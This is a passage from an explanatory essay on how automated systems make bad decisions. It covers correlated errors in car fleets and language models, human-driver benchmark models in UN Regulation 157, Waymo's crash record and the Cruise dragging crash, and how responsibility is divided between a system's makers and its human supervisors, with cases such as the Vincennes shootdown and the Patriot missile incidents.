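| 10 or more | About 1 in 88 million | 5% (all 20) |

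An average error rate does not show this difference. Most groups of 20 human drivers would have at least one collision, and almost none would have more than three. Among fleets, 19 out of 20 would have no collisions and the other would hit the truck every time.

The first error is also stronger evidence of later errors when the cars are identical. After one human driver hits the truck, the next still has a 5% chance of hitting it, whereas after one of the identical cars hits it, the next is certain to do the same as long as nothing has changed. Anyone responsible for a fleet therefore has reason to treat a single odd collision as a warning about every car.

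Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, and statisticians describe the middle ground with a correlation r, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For n encounters with an error probability p, the variance (a measure of how widely the number of errors spreads around its average) is

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

In the example, the variance is 0.95 for the human drivers and 19 for the cars. Even a small correlation matters in a large fleet. With 1,000 encounters and r = 0.1, the variance is about 100 times what it would be for independent drivers, so bad days are far worse than one would expect from the average rate.

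Human errors are not fully independent either. Drivers learn from similar instructors and meet the same misleading signs, so many of them can make the same mistake at a badly designed junction. But some will be driving more slowly, paying closer attention or following someone who has already swerved, and these differences keep the correlation between their errors, r, low.

### Repeating the question

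Testers can measure how consistent a language model's errors are unusually directly, by asking it the same question again under identical conditions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google did this with 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 easy questions in 136 families of four, and the questions within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

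Each model answered every question six times. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their calculated chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers, averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right on only some tries.

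The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaves much like the fleet in the example. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were random and equally likely on every question, it would get all four tries right on about 91% of questions. The actual figure was 97.5%, because nearly all its errors fell on a small set of questions that it always got wrong. A much weaker model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right 68.7% of the time on a single try. It was right at least once in four tries on 83.6% of questions, and on all four tries on 52.6%. Its errors are partly consistent and partly random, so neither column of the table describes it.

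Fixed errors can also be very narrow. For the 12 best models, most families with any failure had it on only one of the four questions, and the model got the other three right on every try. If driving software behaves similarly, every car in a fleet might hit one towed pickup and avoid another at a slightly different angle. An engineer who sees the software pass a near copy of the accident would then learn little about the original.

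Buying from a different supplier may not make errors independent either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models, which come from three competing companies, failed the same question. The models got that question wrong on 78 of 108 tries, while the other three questions in the family together produced 11 wrong tries. Kelly and colleagues do not explain the overlap, but similar training data is an obvious possible cause.

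Four volunteers tried one question from each family without tools, and their individual answers were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics, logic and language and best on reading pictures, while the models showed the reverse order, from 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions down to 83% on vision. Across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the tasks that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. A supervisor who judges by their own sense of difficulty will therefore tend to be less careful on tasks where the model is more likely to be wrong.

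Some of the errors resemble those on Reason's list. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that the researchers had changed and gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise. This closely resembles applying a good rule in the wrong situation. Models also made 132 errors while carrying out simple text procedures, and the smallest models made most of them. In 42 of the 132, the model derived the correct result but then wrote a different final answer, which in a person would be called a slip. But 73% of wrong answers were errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

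These shares depend on labels that another AI model assigned. A second model chose the same cause 84% of the time, which suggests the labels are consistent, but no human annotator validated them. The researchers also picked questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the error rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The evidence about how errors repeat is stronger, since most of the tested models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions.

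### Whether labels end the inquiry

Some safety researchers think that classifying errors does more harm than good. Sidney Dekker contrasts an "old view", in which human error is the cause of an accident, with a "new view", in which it is a symptom of deeper problems in the system. Once an investigator has written "pilot error" or "poor decision", nobody asks why the decision seemed sensible. Leveson makes a related objection that if accidents arise from the way people, software and organisations interact, a label attached to one of them leaves out most of the explanation.

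An example from aviation supports them. Read and colleagues recount how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, who joined a US Army Air Force laboratory in 1942, studied the B-17 bomber, which had an unusual number of crash landings. Pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis noticed that the two switches were identical and next to each other. The errors could accurately have been called slips, and retraining the pilots would have been an obvious response, but he instead put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear control and a wedge on the flap control. The errors virtually disappeared.

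A label can also change meaning as people repeat it. In 94% of crashes in the US crash survey, investigators identified a driver's error as the final failure in the chain of events. Journalists and advocates have often shortened this to "human error causes 94% of crashes", and Read and colleagues note that people use such figures to justify replacing drivers with automation. The shorter version leaves out the other events in the chain. The case of the Camry with bald tyres illustrates their importance, even though its driver was one of the few whom the investigators did not blame.

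A label for a machine's error can also be mistaken for an explanation. Calling the Mountain View crash a "perception error" does not explain why the road authority had let the markings wear away, or why the car sped up when its estimate of the lane's position was uncertain.

Still, there is a strong case for classifying errors when there are thousands of events. Nobody can fully investigate 8,000 interrupted test drives, and without categories it would be hard to notice that misjudgments of road users appear nearly as often as malfunctions. Designers also use lists of error types to anticipate errors, going through a task step by step and asking which ones are credible. Read and colleagues, who want their field to move from individual errors to whole systems, accept that such methods are useful. They also report a view among specialists that the methods work better for identifying possible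 errors than for calculating their probability.

HFACS was meant to take the inquiry beyond the unsafe act, since three of its four levels concern what lay behind it. The air traffic study suggests that this works only if someone collects that information. Dekker's objection therefore applies most strongly to forms and databases that record the act but have no space for the reasons behind it.

A practical approach is to record the failure and its explanation in separate entries, as Chajmowicz and colleagues do. Waymo's recall form has the same two parts. The company described the failure precisely, as a wrong prediction about a vehicle on tow at an angle, but for the cause it wrote "NR". Its blog post describes the geometry that led to the wrong prediction, but not why the software handled that geometry badly or whether anyone had tested it with a vehicle on tow.

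## Judging the decision against what a human operator would have done

An assessor who knows what type of error a machine made still needs a standard for deciding whether it should have done better. Regulators and companies have mostly chosen a human driver. Some use the average driver, some a careful and competent driver, and some a driver whose attention never wanders. Another option is to ask how well the best available machine would have done.

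Judging a single decision is also different from judging a fleet's record. An assessor judges a decision by asking what the chosen driver would have done in that place at that moment, and a record by comparing crash rates over millions of miles. The record doesn't establish whether a particular decision was good, because a fleet with an excellent record can still make a terrible decision, and even a fleet with a poor record gets most of its decisions right.

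### Four yardsticks

The average human driver is a suitable benchmark for a self-driving car's overall safety record, because police count crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. The comparison shows whether replacing human drivers with self-driving cars would make the roads safer. But the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone, so it is a low standard for a machine that has none of these problems. The average is also of little use for judging a single decision. If 90 of 100 drivers would brake in time at a junction and ten would not, there is no average action to compare with the machine's.

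British law already holds people to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and driving below it is the offence of careless driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has a similar standard for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The phrase "careful and competent" doesn't specify how quickly a driver should brake, and it covers more than avoiding crashes. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) complain that simulator tests concentrate on collisions and neglect the rest of good driving. They propose a framework that can score both a single scenario and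 a vehicle's overall behaviour.

Waymo tests its cars against NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a human driver that is stricter than the average. The modeled driver is always looking at the danger when it appears, whereas even a careful real driver may be checking a mirror. Waymo says it is difficult to turn NIEON into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The model therefore suits judging individual decisions but not crash records, which are better compared with the average driver's.

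The fourth yardstick compares the decision with what the best available design would have done, which may be something no person could do. The UN regulation requires automated systems to avoid any collision they can avoid safely, which is expected to include some that a human driver could not prevent. Uber's system would have compared badly at Tempe, because the Volvo's original braking system probably would have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed. However, the standard changes whenever a competitor improves, and outsiders may not know what the best design can do. It can also be too lenient, because a weakness shared by every design would not count against any of them.

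### Turning a driver into a formula

To compare a system with a human driver in a simulator, engineers have to specify when the driver notices a danger, how long they take to react and how hard they brake. The UN regulation specifies this in three ways for a cut-in, where a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead.

The first is a binding formula. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid the collision if

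TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The TTC applies at the moment the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The formula describes a driver who waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². It applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

In situations the binding rules do not cover, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation offers two models of that driver as guidance. Model 1 uses fixed thresholds. Model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, calculates whether the two vehicles' paths are likely to cross and represents a defensive driver who slows down early.

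| | Starts to react when | Delay before braking | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding formula | Tyre is 0.3 m over the marking | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² |
| Model 1 | Vehicle is more than 0.375 m off the centre of its lane | 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to respond | 7.6 m/s², reached after 0.6 s, but only if the TTC is below 2 s |
| Model 2 | Predicted paths conflict | 0.75 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent |

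Model 2 decides how hard to brake from two scores between 0 and 1. The precautionary score is high when the car could not stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked hard, at an assumed 7 m/s² according to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The critical score depends on the gap. For a car that is not yet braking, it starts to rise from 0 at the first of these distances and reaches 1 at the second:

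2 + 0.75v + v² / (2 × 4)

2 + 0.75v + v² / (2 × 6)

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares these three models with another, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which brakes as soon as the car has lost both its forward and its sideways safety margin.

NIEON differs from the UN models because its reaction time depends on the situation. People respond quickly to a child running into the road and more slowly to a car that gradually drifts out of its lane. Waymo's researchers measured how drivers with their eyes on the road responded and fitted a straight line:

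response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the conflict takes to become obvious. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), changing the parameter *a* is similar to choosing a faster or slower percentile of the human population. Waymo uses a smaller *a* for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so its cars have to match a quicker human when vulnerable road users are involved. This priority is sensible, but it means that Waymo sets the difficulty of its own test.

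### One cut-in, three drivers

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a slower car in the next lane is doing 15 m/s. Each car is 1.9 metres wide and in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. When the gap between them is 23.5 metres, the slower car starts to move sideways into the faster car's lane at 1 m/s, without signalling or changing its forward speed.

After 1.1 seconds, its tyre is 0.3 metres over the marking and the gap has shrunk to 12.5 metres, which gives a time to collision of 1.25 seconds. This is above the formula's limit of 1.18 seconds for a closing speed of 10 m/s, so the system has to avoid this collision.

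Model 1 does not avoid it. The slower car has drifted 0.375 metres after 0.375 seconds, and the two delays add another 1.15 seconds, so braking begins at about 1.5 seconds with 8.25 metres left. While the brakes build up to full force, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres and the closing speed falls only to 7.7 m/s. With 2.7 metres left:

impact speed = √(7.7² − 2 × 7.6 × 2.7) ≈ 4.3 m/s

Model 2 starts to react as soon as the slower car moves sideways and brakes 0.75 seconds later, with 16 metres left. Braking at only 4 m/s² would use about 14 of those metres.

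| Driver | Braking starts after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding formula | 1.45 s | Avoids the collision by 0.7 m |
| Model 1 | 1.53 s | Hits the other car at about 4 m/s |
| Model 2 | 0.75 s | Avoids the collision by about 2 m or more |

Model 1 fails because its brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full force. If they acted instantly, it would stop closing the gap with more than a metre and a half to spare, since it brakes harder than the other two models. A small assumption about how quickly brakes reach full force can therefore determine whether an assessor calls a collision preventable.

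In this example the binding formula applies, so a system that hit the other car would fail even though model 1 also hit it. But if the slower car had also braked as it moved across, the formula would not apply. An assessor could use either model as guidance, and the two could lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision.

### Comparing the models with real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both UN models on 38 real near-crashes. The events came from a US project that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual routes for two years. In each, another vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the events and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response. With no braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

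Model 1 braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, by a median of half a second across all 34. It crashed three times, each time because the other vehicle moved across quickly. A person reacts faster when a situation is urgent, but model 1 always takes 1.15 seconds to react. Model 2 never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. It once braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

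The volunteers' perfect score is partly due to the study leaving out crashes, but this probably made little difference because only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, so they were not an obviously careful group. If ordinary young drivers brake sooner than model 1, it is hard to argue that model 1 represents a careful and competent driver.

A machine could match model 1 and still hit vehicles that an ordinary driver would have avoided. Model 2 may classify a collision as preventable when no person could have prevented it, because the model had already slowed down for a harmless wobble several seconds earlier. This fault is unfair to the manufacturer but less dangerous to everyone else than model 1's, unless the machine learns to brake so readily that the drivers behind run into it. The evidence covers only cut-ins in which the driver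 braked rather than steered.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest record to judge, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
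| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The figures include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact while in traffic, whoever was at fault. The last row compares about three crashes with an expected 58. Even after allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot match the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

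Many drivers never report a crash to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. The company therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction without any such correction, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on the correction.

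Comparing automated cars with the wrong human crash rate can make them look almost twice as bad as they are. The US had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing the number of crashes by miles driven gives 1.9 per million miles, while dividing the number of vehicles involved gives 3.3. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so only the second figure is a fair comparison.

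Waymo's own researchers developed the method, published it in peer-reviewed journals and released the data for others to check. The remaining weaknesses are mostly in what the record covers. The record combines many software versions, so it does not strictly reflect the software on the road today. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

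### Other studies of the same cars

The most independent check comes from the insurer-funded IIHS. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of those crashes, over about 50 million miles of driving.

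The headline reduction of 68% covers all police-reportable crashes. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The lower rate of being rear-ended eases the concern that automated cars cause these collisions by braking unpredictably.

IIHS's results varied by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars crashed 4% more often, though the sample was relatively small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo's weighting towards busier districts may explain some of the gap. Neither figure is wrong on the available evidence, but they differ enough that quoting any single percentage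 as the safety of these cars could mislead.

IIHS also depended on mileage that Waymo chose to publish and on crash reports that Waymo wrote, although its analysis was independent. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because a third-party claim is a demand for payment from someone who says the other side was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. But Waymo helped produce this study of its own cars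 and still describes it as under peer review.

### How many miles would prove fewer deaths

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to report as a separate category, and the company says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Simple statistics can show how far would be enough. If deaths happen at random at an average rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is

P(0) = e^(−r × m)

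To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is below the human one, testers need a distance over which human drivers would have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths. That happens when r × m is about 3, so

m = 3 / r

In *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to pass the test. The required distance increases as human drivers become safer. It would be 250 million miles at the rate of about 1.2 from a few years ago, and 272 million at the full-year rate for 2025, which NHTSA (2026) estimated at 1.10.

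A single death makes it much longer, even if another driver caused it.

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 5 | 1,031 million |

A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human one would have only a 55% chance of passing this test by completing 294 million miles without a death. A fleet that was only 20% safer than human drivers would need about 6.6 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it was safer. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause about 68 deaths and the fleet about 54, a difference roughly large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

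These figures are also optimistic for a company like Waymo. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is the wrong benchmark for cars on city streets. The formula treats deaths as independent, but identical cars can repeat the same error, so the real uncertainty is larger. For now, the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths is indirect and comes mainly from the large reduction in serious injuries. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

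### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then wrongly classified the event as a side-impact collision and started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

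Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the three errors Exponent identified. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Together, these errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

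The taxi made two decisions here, and they compare differently with what a human driver would have done. When another vehicle throws someone into the lane, any driver has very little time to respond. An assessor could use a model such as NIEON to estimate whether an attentive person would have stopped in time, and might well find that they would not have.

The decision to pull over is much harder to excuse. It resembles a rule-based mistake, since clearing the lane is a reasonable rule after a knock on the side. But an attentive person would have seen the woman land in front of the car, felt the impact and noticed that she had not reappeared. Even without knowing exactly where she was, they would have realised that moving the car could hurt her. Some people do drive off after hitting a pedestrian, but that is not careful or competent driving.

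None of the reference models would have detected this problem, because they cover only the seconds before a collision. The text of the UN regulation does cover it. If national traffic rules call for a response, the system must respond, for example by coming to a standstill, to any collision that a competent and careful driver could be expected to recognise. The regulation did not apply to Cruise in California, but the second decision would clearly have failed this requirement.

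A crash record would not show the problem either. Waymo's method counts each of its vehicles in a crash once and uses the worst injury anyone suffered. By that method, Cruise's taxi would have added one serious-injury crash to the total. It would have added the same if it had stayed still and the first impact had caused equally serious injuries.

### Whether a good record excuses a strange error

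Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes over 271 million miles, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. If the cars had been in ten more injury crashes, of a kind no attentive person would cause, the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%. People who think a good record excuses strange errors can point out that hundreds of others avoided injury, though nobody can identify them. Taking the cars off the road over the ten crashes would probably cause far more injuries than it prevented. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model that supports this view. In the model, introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones.

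Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of GHSA, an association of US state highway safety officials, makes a similar argument in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths a year.

Critics object to the comparison itself. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than human drivers "better than nothing" but still an unlivable standard. Another objection is that the comparison is unfair, because the people who benefit from a lower average risk are not necessarily the ones who suffer the strange errors. A pedestrian trapped under a car, for example, gains nothing from the crashes the fleet avoided elsewhere. ISO's rule against unreasonable risk to specific road users reflects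 the same concern.

A strange error is also evidence of future risk, because every car with the same software may repeat it. The fleet's good record may only mean that the situation had not come up before.

A fleet's safety record best supports keeping the cars running while their maker corrects the error. It is a much weaker defence of the decision, because the maker rarely has to choose between accepting the error and giving up the cars. The RAND model compares early introduction with delay, and that comparison is not a reason to leave a known danger in place. Waymo does not use its record to define how safe is safe enough. It makes a separate claim that each software release is safe enough before the cars carry passengers.

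It is harder to tell how many errors the public will accept. In one US survey, more than seven in ten drivers said they were afraid to ride in a fully automated vehicle, and more than eight in ten would not let their children or loved ones do so. These answers reflect fear of riding rather than tolerance for errors, and Waymo's passengers have evidently overcome that fear.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it found that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that one strange error can bring down a company. Nobody can know whether regulators would have let the taxis keep running if Cruise had told them everything on the first day. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its parent company, GM, and that the firm's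 report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two.

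## Dividing responsibility between the system's makers and its human supervisors

Companies and armed forces often assign a person to supervise an autonomous system and catch its mistakes. If the system makes a bad decision and the supervisor fails to stop it, the makers can blame the supervisor for not intervening, and the supervisor can blame the makers for building a system that needed intervention. Which of them has the better case depends largely on whether the supervisor had executive control or only the job title that implied it.

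### A test for executive control

A supervisor had executive control over a decision if they had all of these:

- authority to overrule the machine
- information that showed it was going wrong
- enough time to use that information
- the ability to respond correctly.

Someone who lacked any one of these could not have prevented the harm at that moment, but may be to blame for an earlier choice that left them without it.

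Authority is the easiest to check, because rules and job descriptions record it, but it proves little without the rest. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this rule has stayed the same for decades, and courts have kept upholding it, while autopilots took over more of the flying.

It is hard to give supervisors the information they need to check a system's decisions. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using examples from industrial plants and flight decks. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. But the computer may weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow. Bainbridge called checking it an impossible task in that case, because the operator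 can't check decisions as the computer makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Supervisors also tend to accept what an automated aid indicates and stop looking for other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. A company that expected its supervisors to perform like the unaided group would plan for them to miss 3 of every 100 such errors, but they would miss 41. Professionals may do better than students, but both groups could see the gauges, so showing that the correct data was on a screen does not prove that a supervisor was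 informed.

Human supervisors need time to understand what the system is doing before they take over, as well as time to react. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Drivers need less preparation, but in a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), they took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Bainbridge concludes that for failures that develop within seconds, designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If they can't, she argues, nobody should build the process unless the consequences of failure are acceptable.

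Ability includes skill and attention, and automation weakens both. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. That operator then has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This claim draws on Norman Mackworth's work in the 1940s but overstates the decline he found. His volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported each double jump. They caught about 84% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 74% in the second.

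The NTSB reviewed later research for its Tempe investigation and added that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, a problem it calls automation complacency. A company that improves its machine will therefore tend to make the supervisor less reliable at catching the remaining failures, so it cannot assume that the two together are as safe as their separate records suggest.

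Supervisors are still useful. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that human variability is indispensable. The test drivers who interrupted thousands of automated drives in California presumably prevented some collisions. The research limits what a company can reasonably expect of a supervisor, but supervisors are still responsible for some lapses.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

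On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radar and computers, was tracking the airliner correctly. The plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, but the crew concluded that it was descending at fighter-jet speed, possibly to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired at it.

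The correct data was on the Vincennes's screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reports that at least one other ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly. David Carlson, commander of the USS Sides, judged the contact to be an airliner because it was climbing gradually and had none of a fighter's electronic emissions. He did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture. His deference to a system several miles away resembles automation bias.

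*The Fog of War*, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, partly explains the misreading. The Aegis computer had merged the two ships' tracks of the airliner under the number the Sides was using, 4131, and had given the airliner's old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. The radar was right, but the crew were using a track number that now belonged to a different aircraft.

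The crew of the Vincennes had most of the control under this test. They had the authority to hold fire, about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch, and the training to read the display, as the crew of a less advanced ship did. The designers are accountable for the misleading information caused by the reused number, but the crew were still responsible for the decision because anyone who checked could see altitude readings for the right aircraft. This was operator error, made worse by a bad interface. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy's investigation reached a similar conclusion about the crew and the system, although the Pentagon cleared the crew.

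During the invasion of Iraq on 23 March 2003, the software at one battery of the Patriot, a US Army air defence system, classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether the software was wrong. They fired, and both airmen died. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry criticised the software's criteria for such missiles as too broad. It also found that the crew had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms, and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust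 the software.

These crews also had the authority to hold fire, but they had only seconds to contradict the machine, they had to rely mostly on information that came from it, and their training had discouraged them from contradicting it. Most of the responsibility belongs with the people who wrote the classification criteria and designed the training.

The Tornado shootdown may not meet the strict definition of a bad decision. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query and identifies them as friendly. The Tornado's did not answer, and the board thought it had probably failed. If so, a component failure contributed to the decision to fire, as the damaged sensors did to the Learjet crash. But the misclassification came from the aircraft's flight path and the broad criteria, so it was a functional insufficiency whether or not the transponder worked. The lack of a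 reply also gave the crew no reason to doubt the software, since a missile would not have replied either. The F/A-18 case fits the definition better only if that aircraft's transponder was replying.

The table applies the test to both crews and to Uber's supervisor at Tempe.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Uber's supervisor, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Captain gave the order to fire | Crew could hold fire | Could brake or steer at any time |
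| Information | Correct data on screen, but one track number now referred to another aircraft | Software's label, no transponder reply, few outside sources | Clear view of the road; no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Time | About 7 minutes | About 1 minute | 2 to 4 seconds, if watching |
| Ability | Trained crew | Trained to trust the software | Qualified, but alone on a monotonous task |
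| Executive control | Mostly real | Mostly nominal | Real while she was watching, but hard to sustain |

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish, then a researcher at the Data & Society institute in New York, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over what the technology did. Taking the blame protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish says this can happen intentionally or unintentionally.

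One of the main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot wrongly pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The angle between the wings and the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. News reports focused much more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

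At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. They had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

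Both accidents began with a broken part, so neither is purely a case of a machine's bad decision. Blame shifts to the human operator in the same way when nothing breaks, perhaps more easily. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot's failure counts as a malfunction under those rules.

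Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and because the story became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when the person at the controls is the only visible actor.

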